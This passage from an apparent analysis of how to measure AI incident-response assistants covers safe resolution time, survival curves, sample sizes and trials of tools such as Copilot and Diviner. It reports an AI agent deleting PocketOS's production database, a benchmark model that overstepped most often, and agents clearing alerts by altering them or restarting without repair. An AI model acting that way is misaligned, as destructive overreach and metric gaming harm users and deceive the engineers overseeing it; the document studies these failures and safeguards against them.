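| Time to first closure (ordinary MTTR) | (17 × 30 + 3 × 20) / 20 | 28.5 |
| The three failures dropped | (17 × 30) / 17 | 30 |
| Each reopening as a new incident | (17 × 30 + 3 × 20 + 3 × 120) / 23 | 40.4 |
| Clock restarted at reopening | (17 × 30 + 3 × 120) / 20 | 43.5 |
| Time to safe resolution | (17 × 30 + 3 × 260) / 20 | 64.5 |

Ordinary MTTR is more than 50% lower with the assistant than without it, but mean time to safe resolution is 4.5 minutes longer. A difference that small over so few incidents could easily be chance. The three bad repairs lower the ordinary MTTR because they were the quickest to close.

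Dropping the failures makes the comparison unfair, because the 30-minute figure then covers only the assistant's successes, while the 60-minute figure covers every incident handled without it.

A team can restart the clock by accident. Reopening an incident in Rootly's software overwrites its start time, so subtracting the recorded start from the recorded end gives 120 minutes instead of 260. The original start is still in the incident's timeline.

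A median does not solve the problem. Rootly recommends it because one long outage can distort a mean, but the median time to safe resolution here is 30 minutes and would still be 30 if the three failures had taken a month. The 90th percentile, which Rootly also recommends, is 260 minutes and does reflect the failures. GitLab's count of incidents longer than an hour would also include them if incidents were timed to safe resolution, but the count is zero if timing stops at the first closure.

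### Choices that change the result

The three failed repairs held for two hours before failing. With a one-hour window, they would have counted as safe, and the mean time to safe resolution would have been 28.5 minutes, the same as the ordinary MTTR.

Benchmarks often use much shorter windows. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, count a service as healthy after three good checks ten seconds apart. That may be enough to compare methods on an injected fault, but a service with a slow memory leak could easily pass. A production window should last until the conditions that caused the fault have recurred. The shop's payment page was slow only under heavy traffic, so a repair made in the afternoon needs to hold through the next day's noon traffic.

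The follow-up for recurrence can be much longer. Under the EU rules, incidents with the same apparent root cause that occur at least twice within six months count together as one major incident if their combined effects are large enough. Unrelated faults will also occur during a long follow-up, so somebody has to decide whether a new failure has the old cause. It makes sense to choose the main window before seeing any results, and then check whether a shorter or longer one changes the conclusion.

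Recent incidents will not have completed their follow-up when the evaluator calculates the result, so the evaluator should exclude every incident that began after a cutoff date, whatever its outcome. Excluding only those with an uncertain outcome would over-represent simple incidents.

**Review time.** Time to safe resolution should include the wait for a person to approve a repair, because users are waiting too. Electropedia's *repair time* excludes administrative delays, so a company that used that definition could leave approval queues out of its figures. *MTTR-A* (2025), which timed recovery in multi-agent systems, found that most automatic recoveries took seconds and that recoveries needing human approval were the slowest. It split each recovery into detection, decision and execution, and the approval wait showed up mainly in execution, where a reader might not look for it.

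Time to safe resolution also includes the model's own running time, which would be left out if the clock started when the agent issued its command. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), an agent needed about 13 seconds to choose a recovery action. For services that took about a minute to restart, the agent was still around 2% faster than Kubernetes restarting them automatically. For services that restarted in 10 seconds, the agent took 23 seconds in all, 2.3 times as long as the automatic restart.

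A review held after the service is back does not extend the time unless it finds damage that somebody then has to repair.

The assistant should not certify that its own repair is safe, and neither should a responder whose performance target is a short MTTR. Automatic checks can show whether the indicators stayed within bounds, and an independent log can show whether any action went beyond the permitted scope. The team that owns the data should confirm that the data are intact, since it knows what the records should contain. The US government's Cybersecurity Framework, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *RC — Recover*, calls for verifying restored assets and declaring the end of recovery "based on criteria".

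Certification can come days later without changing the resolution time, because the certifier records when the system became safe. However, any check that must be done before users get the service back counts toward that time. For example, restoring infected data could restart an attack, so the time that Bradley and Thomson allow for scanning backups should be included.

**Reopened and merged incidents.** As with vulnerabilities, a reopened incident should keep its original start time. Duplicate reports of one outage should become a single record with the earliest start and the final safe end. GitLab includes merged and cancelled incidents in its figures if they have a resolution time, whereas Rootly advises leaving out duplicates and false alarms. Counting duplicates can reverse a result. If each of the assistant's three long incidents had a duplicate merged after five minutes, counting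 the duplicates would lower the mean time to safe resolution from 64.5 minutes to 56.7, making the assistant appear faster than the 60 minutes without it. An assistant that opens incidents automatically may well produce more duplicates than people do.

### Incidents that never reach a safe resolution

If the assistant restores service in a 21st incident after 15 minutes, but does so by deleting a week of orders that have no backup, ordinary MTTR improves from 28.5 minutes to 27.9. The mean time to safe resolution becomes undefined, because the orders can't be recovered and the incident therefore has no safe resolution time. Leaving the incident out would keep the mean at 64.5 minutes and hide the loss.

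An incident that is still open when the evaluator stops collecting data is censored, like an unfixed vulnerability. Waiting longer would reveal its time to safe resolution, but it would not recover the deleted orders. Their loss is a competing outcome, an event that rules out the one the evaluator is timing.

#### The restricted mean

A restricted mean gives a usable average in both cases by counting time only up to a fixed horizon $\tau$. If the evaluator has followed every incident that long, and $T_i$ is the time to safe resolution, then

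$$\text{Restricted mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i,\tau)$$

An incident not safely resolved by the horizon $\tau$ counts as $\tau$. With a horizon of 240 minutes, the assistant's 17 good repairs count as 30 minutes each and the other four incidents as 240, so the restricted mean is (17 × 30 + 4 × 240) / 21, or 70 minutes. If every incident without the assistant took between 40 and 90 minutes, their restricted mean is still 60 minutes, because all of them ended before the horizon.

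The comparison depends on the horizon. With a horizon of 120 minutes, the assistant's restricted mean is only 47 minutes, which makes the assistant look faster. The two means are equal at a horizon of about 188 minutes. The company should choose the horizon in advance, for example from the longest outage it could tolerate. Even with a sensible horizon, permanent data loss counts as no worse than a four-hour outage, so the company has to report the number of such losses beside the average.

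The effect is large in published results too. Cai and colleagues compared four ways of repairing five injected faults in a demonstration social network, allowing 300 seconds for recovery. Their own method, GuardedAct, first tries each repair in a simulated copy and passes risky ones to a person. Cai and colleagues don't say how they treated unrecovered trials when calculating MTTR, but they probably left them out. When a model acted directly, 36% of trials did not recover. Counted at 300 seconds each, those trials alone would have contributed 108 seconds to the average. The last column shows the average with unrecovered trials counted at 300 seconds, calculated from the paper's figures on the assumption that the published MTTR excludes them.

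| Method | Recovered | Reported MTTR | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 59.6 s | 146 s |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 60.0 s | 142 s |
| Model limited to five kinds of action | 78.0% | 52.6 s | 107 s |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 61.4 s | 91 s |

GuardedAct has the longest reported MTTR but the shortest restricted mean. Both measure time to recovery, not time to safe resolution. GuardedAct degraded 5.2% of previously healthy services and the unrestricted model degraded 25.6%, but Cai and colleagues do not report how many recovered trials included such damage. GuardedAct also passed 35% of its actions to a person, and a real reviewer might take longer than the full five minutes.

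#### The share safely resolved over time

A curve of the share of incidents safely resolved by each time $t$ can be drawn without choosing a horizon, and it still shows the failures. At any moment, an incident is open, has closed safely, or has closed unsafely, meaning the closure later failed one of the conditions. The table shows the 21 incidents handled with the assistant over time. Its last column also counts reopened incidents once they are safely resolved.

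| Minutes since impact | Not yet closed | First closure unsafe | First closure safe | Safely resolved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 19% | 81% | 81% |
| 260 | 0% | 19% | 81% | 95% |

At 30 minutes, the assistant has safely resolved 81% of its incidents, while the engineers working without it have resolved none. At 90 minutes, the assistant is still at 81%, but the engineers have reached 100%. The figures of 64.5 and 70 minutes don't show this reversal. A company that mainly wants to avoid short outages might prefer the assistant, but one that cannot tolerate a four-hour outage or a lost database should not.

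Standard survival software can produce the wrong curve if the evaluator marks unsafe closures as censored, because it then treats those incidents as if they were as likely to be resolved safely as the ones still open. Here, the 17 incidents still open after 20 minutes all closed safely at 30, so the software would estimate that 100% of incidents are safely resolved by then, the same result as dropping the failures.

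The correct estimate for safe first closures treats an unsafe closure as an outcome of its own:

$$F_{\text{safe}}(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} S(t_j^-)\,\frac{d_j}{n_j}$$

The sum runs over the times $t_j$ at which incidents closed. $S(t_j^-)$ is the estimated share of incidents that had not closed in either way just before $t_j$, $n_j$ is the number still open and under observation, and $d_j$ is the number that closed safely at $t_j$.

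Suppose a 22nd incident had been open for 25 minutes when data collection ended. Four of the 22 had closed unsafely by the 25-minute mark, so $S$ is 18/22. All 17 incidents still under observation closed safely at 30 minutes, so the estimated share resolved safely is 18/22 × 17/17, or 82%. This assumes that the unfinished incident would also have closed safely at 30 minutes. Counting it as a failure would give 77%.

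That assumption is reasonable when data collection ends on a date fixed in advance. It fails if the evaluator stops the clock whenever an engineer takes over from the assistant, because engineers take over the difficult incidents. Microsoft's *Track incident value* describes a dashboard that sorts incidents by whether the agent mitigated them alone, assisted, or left them to a person. These categories show how the work was divided, but an average over only the incidents the agent mitigated alone would leave out most of the difficult ones. The clock should keep running after a handover until the incident is safely resolved, whoever resolves it.

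If every incident in both groups reached a safe resolution, the plain mean is still worth reporting, because multiplying it by the number of incidents gives the total time. The curve should accompany it. If any incident is censored or has no safe resolution, the restricted mean has to replace the plain mean.

### Time saved after human review

How long an incident lasts is different from how much work it takes. In the results for *Diviner*, end-to-end incident time was about 52% lower with the agent, but the effort people spent before mitigation was only about 15% lower. An outage can be shorter even though several engineers stand by to check the assistant's work, and ten minutes of review by three people adds up to half an hour of work.

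Ali and colleagues calculate the share of working time saved after subtracting review:

$$\text{Net time saved} = 1 - \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{generation}} + \bar{t}_{\text{review}}}{\bar{t}_{\text{manual}}}$$

Here $\bar{t}_{\text{manual}}$ is the average time the task takes without the assistant, $\bar{t}_{\text{generation}}$ is the time the assistant takes, and $\bar{t}_{\text{review}}$ is the time people spend checking its output. If an engineer takes 40 minutes to diagnose and repair a fault alone, and the assistant takes 6 minutes and review takes 12, the net saving is 1 − 18/40, or 55%.

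For incidents, the numerator should also include rework. If three of the 20 repairs fail and each takes another 100 minutes of an engineer's time, the average rises by 15 minutes per incident and the saving falls from 55% to about 18%.

The manual time needs to be measured as carefully as the assisted time. In a bank's trial of AI-rewritten procedures, Ali and colleagues report that the time spent per document fell from 27.4 hours to 2.9. The documents' owners estimated both figures, and nobody graded the new versions for missing required steps. Ali and colleagues accept such estimates for deciding what to try first, but want timed, matched tasks before anyone claims a time saving.

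Shortening the review is the easiest way to raise the net saving, but it can add more time than it saves. Suppose that 10% of the assistant's repairs are wrong, and each wrong repair that the review misses causes 240 minutes of extra work. A 12-minute review that catches 80% of the errors leaves an average of 4.8 minutes of extra work per incident, while a 4-minute review that catches 40% leaves 14.4 minutes. The shorter review takes 8 fewer minutes but adds 9.6 minutes of extra work, a net loss of 1.6 minutes per incident.

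The catch rates in this example are invented, and real ones are scarce. Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent, well-cited drafts, and that this share falls as the drafts improve. They have not tested this yet, so a company that wants to shorten its reviews would first have to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch.

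## Testing whether the assistant shortens incidents

Suppose the shop's mean time to safe resolution fell from 90 minutes last year to 75 this year with the assistant. The assistant may have caused the drop, but it could also be due to chance or to easier incidents this year.

### Why the average is unstable

Most incidents are short, and a few last so long that they dominate the average. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) held 1,803 public incident reports from 598 organizations when it launched in 2021, according to ITOps Times. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that 53% of the incidents ended within two hours, with a long tail of slower ones.

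Davidovič (2021), in the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used a simulation to test whether an average of such durations can reveal an improvement. The data came from three companies, which had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents in total, including 173, 103 and 609 in 2019 (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). The simulation drew two random samples of incidents, shortened every incident in one of them by 10%, and compared the two. Each sample contained about 50 to 300 incidents, depending on the company.

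The online analysis *Measuring Incident Duration* reports that the average did not reliably fall when incidents really were 10% shorter, and that it sometimes fell when nothing had changed. Davidovič makes exceptions for very large data sets, such as records of hard disk failures, and for very large improvements, such as an 80% reduction.

The second company's figures show how much chance can affect a comparison of average durations. Its median incident lasted 67 minutes, but one in 20 lasted longer than 528. If the durations are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the mean is about 145 minutes, and nearly three quarters of incidents are shorter than that. With two samples of 50 such incidents, a real 10% reduction would fail to produce a lower average roughly 40% of the time. If nothing had changed, the average would still fall by 10% or more about as often. With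 samples of 300, each error would still occur about a quarter of the time.

The average also depends on the mix of incidents. Suppose a company has 80 incidents of 10 minutes and 20 of 120 minutes, for an average of 32 minutes. If an assistant prevents all the short ones, the average rises to 120 minutes, although total downtime falls from 3,200 minutes to 2,400. An evaluator should therefore report the number of incidents and the total downtime alongside any average.

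The VOID researchers concluded that organizations should stop using MTTR, and noise is only one of their reasons. Their database had grown to nearly 10,000 reports by 2022 (VOID, 2022). Verica announced that the researchers had found no relationship between an incident's duration and its severity. Nash calls duration "shallow" data because two incidents of the same length can involve very different risks and degrees of surprise. The researchers recommend tracking service-level objectives and the number of people and teams an incident involves.

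Companies choose which incidents to publish, so duration and severity may be linked in a company's full internal records even if the published ones show no link. Duration is still useful for testing an assistant, because a shorter outage is better for users when the fault is the same. But since duration may not indicate severity, an evaluator should also measure harm directly, for example by counting failed requests.

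### What medians and logarithms recover

InfoQ suggests that the median may represent incident durations better than the mean. But Davidovič found that neither the median nor the 95th percentile detected a 10% improvement well. The geometric mean worked with samples of 500 or more.

To calculate a geometric mean, the evaluator averages the logarithms of the durations and converts the result back to minutes:

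$$\text{Geometric mean} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln T_i\right)$$

For incidents of 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary mean is about 87. The geometric mean averages durations on a log scale, where a 10% reduction is the same size for a short incident as for a long one, so a single long outage has much less influence on it than on the ordinary mean.

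*Measuring Incident Duration* agrees that organizations should drop the ordinary mean but argues that they should still measure duration. It simulates incidents whose durations are log-normal, with a spread close to that of Davidovič's second company. It then compares the logarithms of the groups' durations using a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. A simulation counts as a success if the geometric mean falls and the difference is statistically significant.

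| Incidents per group | True reduction | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |

In this analysis, the recommended sample for detecting a 10% reduction is therefore 4,000 incidents per group, eight times Davidovič's 500. Much of the difference probably comes from different definitions of success. With 500 incidents per group and the same spread, the geometric mean would fall about 91% of the time, but the fall would be statistically significant only about 27% of the time.

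Both sides of the dispute are partly right. A company with 100 incidents a year can detect that an assistant has halved incident durations, but it can't detect a 10% improvement from durations, whichever average it uses. Even the estimate of a halving is rough. In the simulations of a 50% reduction, the middle half of the results ranged from 44% to 56%.

The t-test on logarithms works best when durations are close to log-normal, and VOID's 2022 report found that some organizations' durations are not. The evaluator should plot the logarithms before relying on the test.

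A geometric mean can also improve when users are worse off. Suppose nine incidents take 30 minutes each and a tenth takes ten hours. With an assistant, the nine take 15 minutes each and the tenth takes 20 hours. The geometric mean falls by 43%, but the ordinary mean rises from 87 minutes to more than 133. A log-scale test can be used to decide whether the typical incident became shorter, but total downtime and the longest incidents need to be reported separately.

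### How many incidents a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate the necessary sample before the test begins. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log durations and $r$ is the reduction to detect, the number of incidents in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{[\ln(1-r)]^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting apparent changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test will detect a real reduction of size $r$ four times out of five. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.2, close to that of Davidovič's second company. The last column assumes 100 incidents a year, split evenly between the two groups.

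| Reduction to detect | Incidents per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,036 | 41 years |
| 20% | about 454 | 9 years |
| 30% | about 178 | 3½ years |
| 44% | about 67 | 16 months |
| 70% | about 16 | 4 months |

A small company that finds no significant difference after a year has therefore learned little about whether its assistant saves 10% or 20%.

Adjusting for known differences between incidents reduces the number of incidents needed. If severity and alert type together explain 30% of the variance in log duration, a regression that includes them needs about 1,425 incidents per group instead of 2,036 to detect a 10% reduction in duration. The evaluator has to choose these variables in advance, because trying many combinations will eventually produce a significant result by chance.

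The test needs more incidents if engineers often leave the assistant unopened. Suppose the assistant shortens incidents by 44%, but engineers open it in only half of the incidents assigned to it. The geometric mean duration for the whole assigned group then falls by only 25%, and the test needs about 270 incidents per group instead of 67. Excluding the incidents where nobody opened the assistant could bias the result, because those may be the ones that engineers judged too hard for it.

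### Comparisons without random assignment

Including more incidents in a test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a biased comparison. The table lists five ways to test an assistant and the main bias in each.

| Design | What it compares | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Incidents before and after the assistant arrived | Other changes made at the same time |
| Matched incidents | Assisted incidents and similar unassisted ones | Differences in difficulty that the records don't show |
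| Staggered rollout | Teams with the assistant and teams still waiting for it | Keener or better-staffed teams going first |
| Randomised by incident | Incidents assigned by a coin toss | Engineers using what the assistant taught them in unassisted incidents |
| Randomised by team | Teams assigned by a coin toss | Too few teams to balance out their differences |

In *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time*, Donoghue writes that Salesforce cut response time for its common Severity 2 incidents by about 70–80%. This appears to be a before-and-after comparison. The figure is self-reported, since Donoghue leads the company's incident response team, and the article gives no sample size, control group or method.

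The article describes new anomaly detection, automatic ranking of affected customers and automated repair procedures alongside the language-model agents, so the comparison can't isolate the agents' effect. If Salesforce started the project after an unusually bad period, its incidents would probably have become shorter anyway. Chance is probably a smaller problem, because about 16 incidents per group are usually enough to detect a 70% reduction.

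**Assisted and unassisted incidents.** Companies often compare incidents where engineers used the assistant with those where they didn't. This is misleading if engineers use the assistant mainly on easy cases. Suppose easy incidents take 30 minutes and hard ones take 180, with or without the assistant, and engineers use it on 80 of 100 easy incidents and 20 of 100 hard ones. Assisted incidents then average 60 minutes and unassisted ones 150, even though the assistant saved no time.

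| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy incidents | 80 at 30 minutes | 20 at 30 minutes |
| Hard incidents | 20 at 180 minutes | 80 at 180 minutes |
| Mean | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Median | 30 minutes | 180 minutes |

The assistant has no effect here, yet its mean time is 60% lower and its median 83% lower. Microsoft's dashboard for its Azure operations agent makes the same comparison between the agent's median time to mitigate and the human median. It shows a percentage only when the agent is faster, so a manager who sees no percentage might not realise that the agent was slower.

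The bias can also make the assistant look slower than it is. Engineers may turn to the assistant only when they are stuck, and a long incident gives them more time to open it.

*Diviner*, which describes Meta's diagnostic agent, reports one of the largest comparisons of assisted and unassisted incidents. Time from detection to mitigation was 52% shorter in assisted incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.7% to 57.9%. The interval makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not account for bias. The researchers note that differences in adoption, incident mix, staffing or monitoring could have contributed to the reduction.

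The 52% reduction also applies only to groups whose own experts had written diagnostic procedures for the agent. Where nobody had done this, the reduction was between zero and 10%. The procedures may be what makes the agent useful, but teams that take the time to write them may also have been improving their incident response in other ways. The agent found the exact root cause in 45% of the scored investigations and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Some time saving is therefore plausible, but its size can't be determined from these rates.

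Matching can remove part of the bias by comparing incidents on the same service, with the same kind of alert and at a similar time of day. The evaluator should match only on facts known before the assistant started. Final severity is a poor choice because a quick repair can keep a serious fault from becoming a severe incident. Matching on final severity would pair that incident with an unassisted one that was minor from the start, which would hide the assistant's benefit.

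In a staggered rollout, teams receive the assistant at different times, and those still waiting show what would have happened without it. If the average incident length falls from 100 minutes to 70 in teams with the assistant and from 100 to 85 in the others, 15 of the 30 minutes saved probably have another cause. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Choosing the order of the teams at random makes that assumption much safer than letting them volunteer.

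*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organizations that had adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security and IT teams, with 88 similar ones that had not. It applied difference-in-differences to 95,522 incidents and found that mean time to resolution was 30.13% lower three months after adoption.

This is weaker evidence than the number of incidents suggests. The organizations chose whether to adopt Copilot, so the meaningful sample is 177 organizations. The p-value was 0.0487, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and there was no significant difference in the earlier months. If three independent months each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 14%. The analysis also includes only incidents resolved within 12 hours. If Copilot had prolonged an incident from 11 hours to 13, excluding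 that incident from the average would have made Copilot look faster.

In *Generative AI in Live Operations* (2025), Bono, Grana and colleagues at Microsoft also examined whether closed security incidents stayed closed, which matters for a safe resolution. Copilot adoption was associated with a 68% lower probability that an incident was reopened. Without the researchers' filtering of the data, the difference was 19% and not significant, so the result depends heavily on which incidents are included. Organizations with Copilot also resolved conflicts between device policies 54% faster. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that Copilot was the cause, because of unmeasured differences between the organizations.

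### Random assignment in live operations

Random assignment prevents engineers from picking easy cases for the assistant. When an alert fires, software can randomly decide whether to include the assistant, before anyone knows how hard the incident is. Alerts from the same outage should share one assignment. The evaluator should compare the groups as assigned, even if an engineer ignored the assistant or used another one.

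Engineers may reuse what the assistant taught them, such as a useful log query, in later unassisted incidents, which makes the assistant look less useful than it is. Randomising by team largely avoids this but needs a bigger sample, because incidents within one team tend to resemble each other. With $m$ incidents per team and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number of incidents needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 20 incidents per team and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so detecting a 10% reduction takes almost 4,000 incidents per group.

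Few companies have that many incidents, but Google may. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google measured the 10% reduction in mean time to mitigate from its suggested causes with A/B testing, in which some incidents or engineers get a tool and others don't. If assignment was properly random, this is the strongest design behind any of the published time savings from live operations. But the paper does not report the sample size, the uncertainty, or whether Google randomised incidents, engineers or teams. Even with 2,036 incidents per group, the 95% interval around a 10% reduction would run from about 3% to 16%.

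Google reports a much larger reduction, about 44%, for its investigation dashboards. These collect the relevant evidence for an incident on one page and run automatic checks, using more than a hundred troubleshooting programs written by product teams. The 44% applies only to "supported incidents", and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe how they made the comparison. Incidents that already have a troubleshooting program are probably more familiar than the rest, and familiar incidents are usually easier to fix.

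If supported incidents made up a fifth of all downtime, cutting their downtime by 44% would lower the total by about 9%. The two figures therefore do not show that the dashboards work four times as well as the suggested causes. Both results also measure mitigation rather than safe resolution.

### Randomised trials on set tasks

A trial in a test environment can give every participant the same incident, which removes most of the variation that makes live results noisy. Microsoft has run several such trials of its own products.

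Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, had 147 security professionals and 149 novices investigate two simulated attacks, one using ransomware and one using a compromised email account. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, gave 181 freelancers tasks such as finding out why a user could not sign in. In both studies, a randomly chosen half of the participants had Copilot. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 analysts sort emails that employees had reported as suspicious.

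| Trial | Accuracy with the assistant | Time with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 7% higher | 23% less |
| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 35% higher | 26% less |
| Bono and Xu, IT administrators | 34.5% higher | 29.8% less |
| Bono, phishing analysts | F1 score 77% higher | No significant difference per email |

To calculate the time savings in the first three rows, the researchers estimated how long people without Copilot would have needed to match the accuracy of those with it. This adjustment is reasonable because people who give up and guess finish quickly, but it means the savings are estimates, not measured differences.

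Copilot's effect on speed varied by task, which the overall figures don't show. The professionals wrote incident summaries 46% faster with Copilot, but they took 26% longer on the task about how to respond to the attack and were not significantly more accurate on it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that Copilot's loading time of 20 seconds or more caused the slowdown, since this was by far the shortest task. They graded the summaries by counting key facts and did not penalize unsupported claims, so a summary could score well and still contain hallucinations.

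The novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only five minutes longer. Some of that group gave up early, which shrinks the measured gap. Even so, users' estimates are a poor substitute for timing.

In the administrators' trial, Copilot helped most when people had to answer in their own words. The group with Copilot reported 146% more relevant facts and took 61% less time on these questions. On multiple-choice questions, the 12% gain in accuracy was not significant. A quarter of the comparison group said they had used another AI tool, usually ChatGPT, so the trial measures what Copilot adds to the tools people already use. Participants had read-only access and did not repair anything.

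The phishing trial is the most informative of the three on human review. Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know an agent had chosen it.

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure and the 77% gain in the table are based on the assumption that people never look at the emails the agent clears. When analysts reviewed the whole queue, they averaged 50.5 seconds per email with the agent and 56.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bono estimates that 83% of the productivity gain comes from reviewing fewer emails and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

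The best results also depend on the agent making no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the original collection. To see how analysts would handle errors, Bono planted some false verdicts. Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people check the emails that the agent clears. But analysts missed far fewer of these threats when they hadn't seen the verdict, so a company could instead have them judge a sample of the cleared emails without showing them what the agent decided.

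In a conference announcement, Microsoft (2026) cites "independent" randomised studies of the phishing agent in which verdicts were 77% more accurate. That figure matches the one reported by Bono, who works for Microsoft. A commercial interest doesn't make a randomised trial wrong, but a buyer should know who ran it.

None of these trials tested whether a repair holds. *Helpful or Harmful* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial that will do so for vulnerability fixes. Hidden security tests will check whether each patch removes the flaw or only passes the tests that the developer could see. Sixty freelance developers will each patch two programs with an assistant and two without, and the two groups will swap conditions so that every program is attempted both with and without the assistant. Each task has a 30-minute limit, and the researchers will treat unfinished tasks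 as censored instead of dropping them.

In a pilot with eight doctoral students, the mean time was 13.8 minutes with the assistant and 15.6 without. Eight of the 16 assisted patches passed all the security tests, compared with seven of the 16 manual ones. Two manual patches passed the functional tests but left a security hole, while no assisted patch did. The researchers expect the opposite pattern for such patches in the full trial. The pilot is far too small to settle the question, and its model, GPT-4o-mini, is old. A company could use the same design with its own engineers, replacing the programs with faults in a test copy of its service and the hidden tests with checks that the repair holds.

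## How speed and correctness scores can mislead

A good trial can show that an assistant shortens incidents and diagnoses them more accurately. Many people would conclude that the assistant is also safer and can do more without approval. Their argument has four premises:

1. Users suffer less harm from a shorter incident.
2. The assistant shortens incidents.
3. A more accurate assistant makes fewer mistakes.
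4. Fewer mistakes cause less harm.

A trial can establish that incidents became shorter. The other premises depend on conditions that scores for speed and accuracy do not cover.

### The size of a mistake

Higher accuracy means fewer mistakes only if the number of decisions stays the same. Companies tend to give a more accurate assistant more to do, so its total number of mistakes can rise while its error rate falls. Similarly, the change failure rate can fall while the number of failed changes rises.

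Mistakes also differ in size. If $p_k$ is the probability of making mistake $k$ in an incident and $d_k$ is the damage it does, and an incident involves at most one mistake, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = 1-\sum_k p_k, \qquad \text{Expected harm per incident} = \sum_k p_k\,d_k$$

Accuracy doesn't measure how much damage each mistake does, so a more accurate assistant can do more harm. Suppose assistant A gets 60 of 1,000 incidents wrong, and each mistake prolongs an outage by 15 minutes, for a total of 900 minutes. Assistant B gets only ten wrong. Nine of these mistakes also prolong an outage by 15 minutes each, but in the tenth B deletes a database and the service is down for five days. B is 99% accurate and A only 94%, yet B causes about eight times as much outage time. If B makes its worst mistake once in 1,000 incidents, about nine in ten trials of 100 incidents would not include it.

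Better models may make fewer serious mistakes on average, as well as fewer small ones, but in UnderSpecBench the model with the most safe successes also overstepped most often. In April 2026, an AI agent destroyed the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship at the time, and the project's settings included explicit safety rules. The company's founder stresses the quality of the model in a first-hand account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). This case shows that a leading model can still make serious mistakes, though not how common they are.

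### Less time to notice

A fast agent also leaves people less time to notice a mistake. If it takes $r$ actions a minute and somebody needs $d$ minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, it will take about $r \times d$ more actions before it stops. With a ten-minute delay, an engineer who makes a change every five minutes will make two more changes, while an agent that acts every ten seconds will make 60.

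Google's safeguards address both parts of this product. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe rate limits, automatic circuit breakers that stop a runaway agent, and a "red button" that lets engineers pause all agent actions in progress. These safeguards work best against a long series of harmful actions and would have done little to protect PocketOS, where a single call did all the damage.

A delay helps more with a single destructive action. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard. Deletions through its API took effect at once, and the agent used the API. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable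 thing fast". Such a delay barely affects resolution times, because repairs seldom require permanent deletion.

Other precautions do take time, and an MTTR target discourages them. A check that adds two minutes to every incident raises the average by two minutes, but the disasters it prevents don't appear in the figures.

Hurried security fixes can cause outages too. In the week of 11 to 17 November 2026, outages hit US banks, Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, among others. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that IT teams were rushing to fix flaws AI had found, and that some patches caused system failures. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes the failures at banks and the National Security Agency to a rapid succession of such patches, but argues that leaving the flaws unpatched would have been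 more dangerous.

That may well be right, though it is hard to compare outages that happened with attacks that didn't. Outages that week were also up only "a little bit" compared with the previous 52 weeks, according to an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Still, a company that tracked only its mean time to remediate would have recorded a patch that took down its service as a quick success.

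### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. In operations, this can happen without dishonesty. After each mitigation, Google's AI Operator waits for a set period and finishes if the alert has cleared. But an agent can also clear an alert by changing the alert rather than fixing the problem. AI Operator has to choose from a curated list of actions, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, but an agent with general access to a system may not be restricted in this way.

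The table lists four ways to improve a score without improving the service, and a companion measure that exposes each.

| Shortcut | Scores that improve | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing an alert or raising its threshold | Number of incidents, often MTTR | Failed and slow requests, counted whether or not an alert fires |
| Restarting without repair | Time to mitigate | Recurrences of the same fault, and total downtime |
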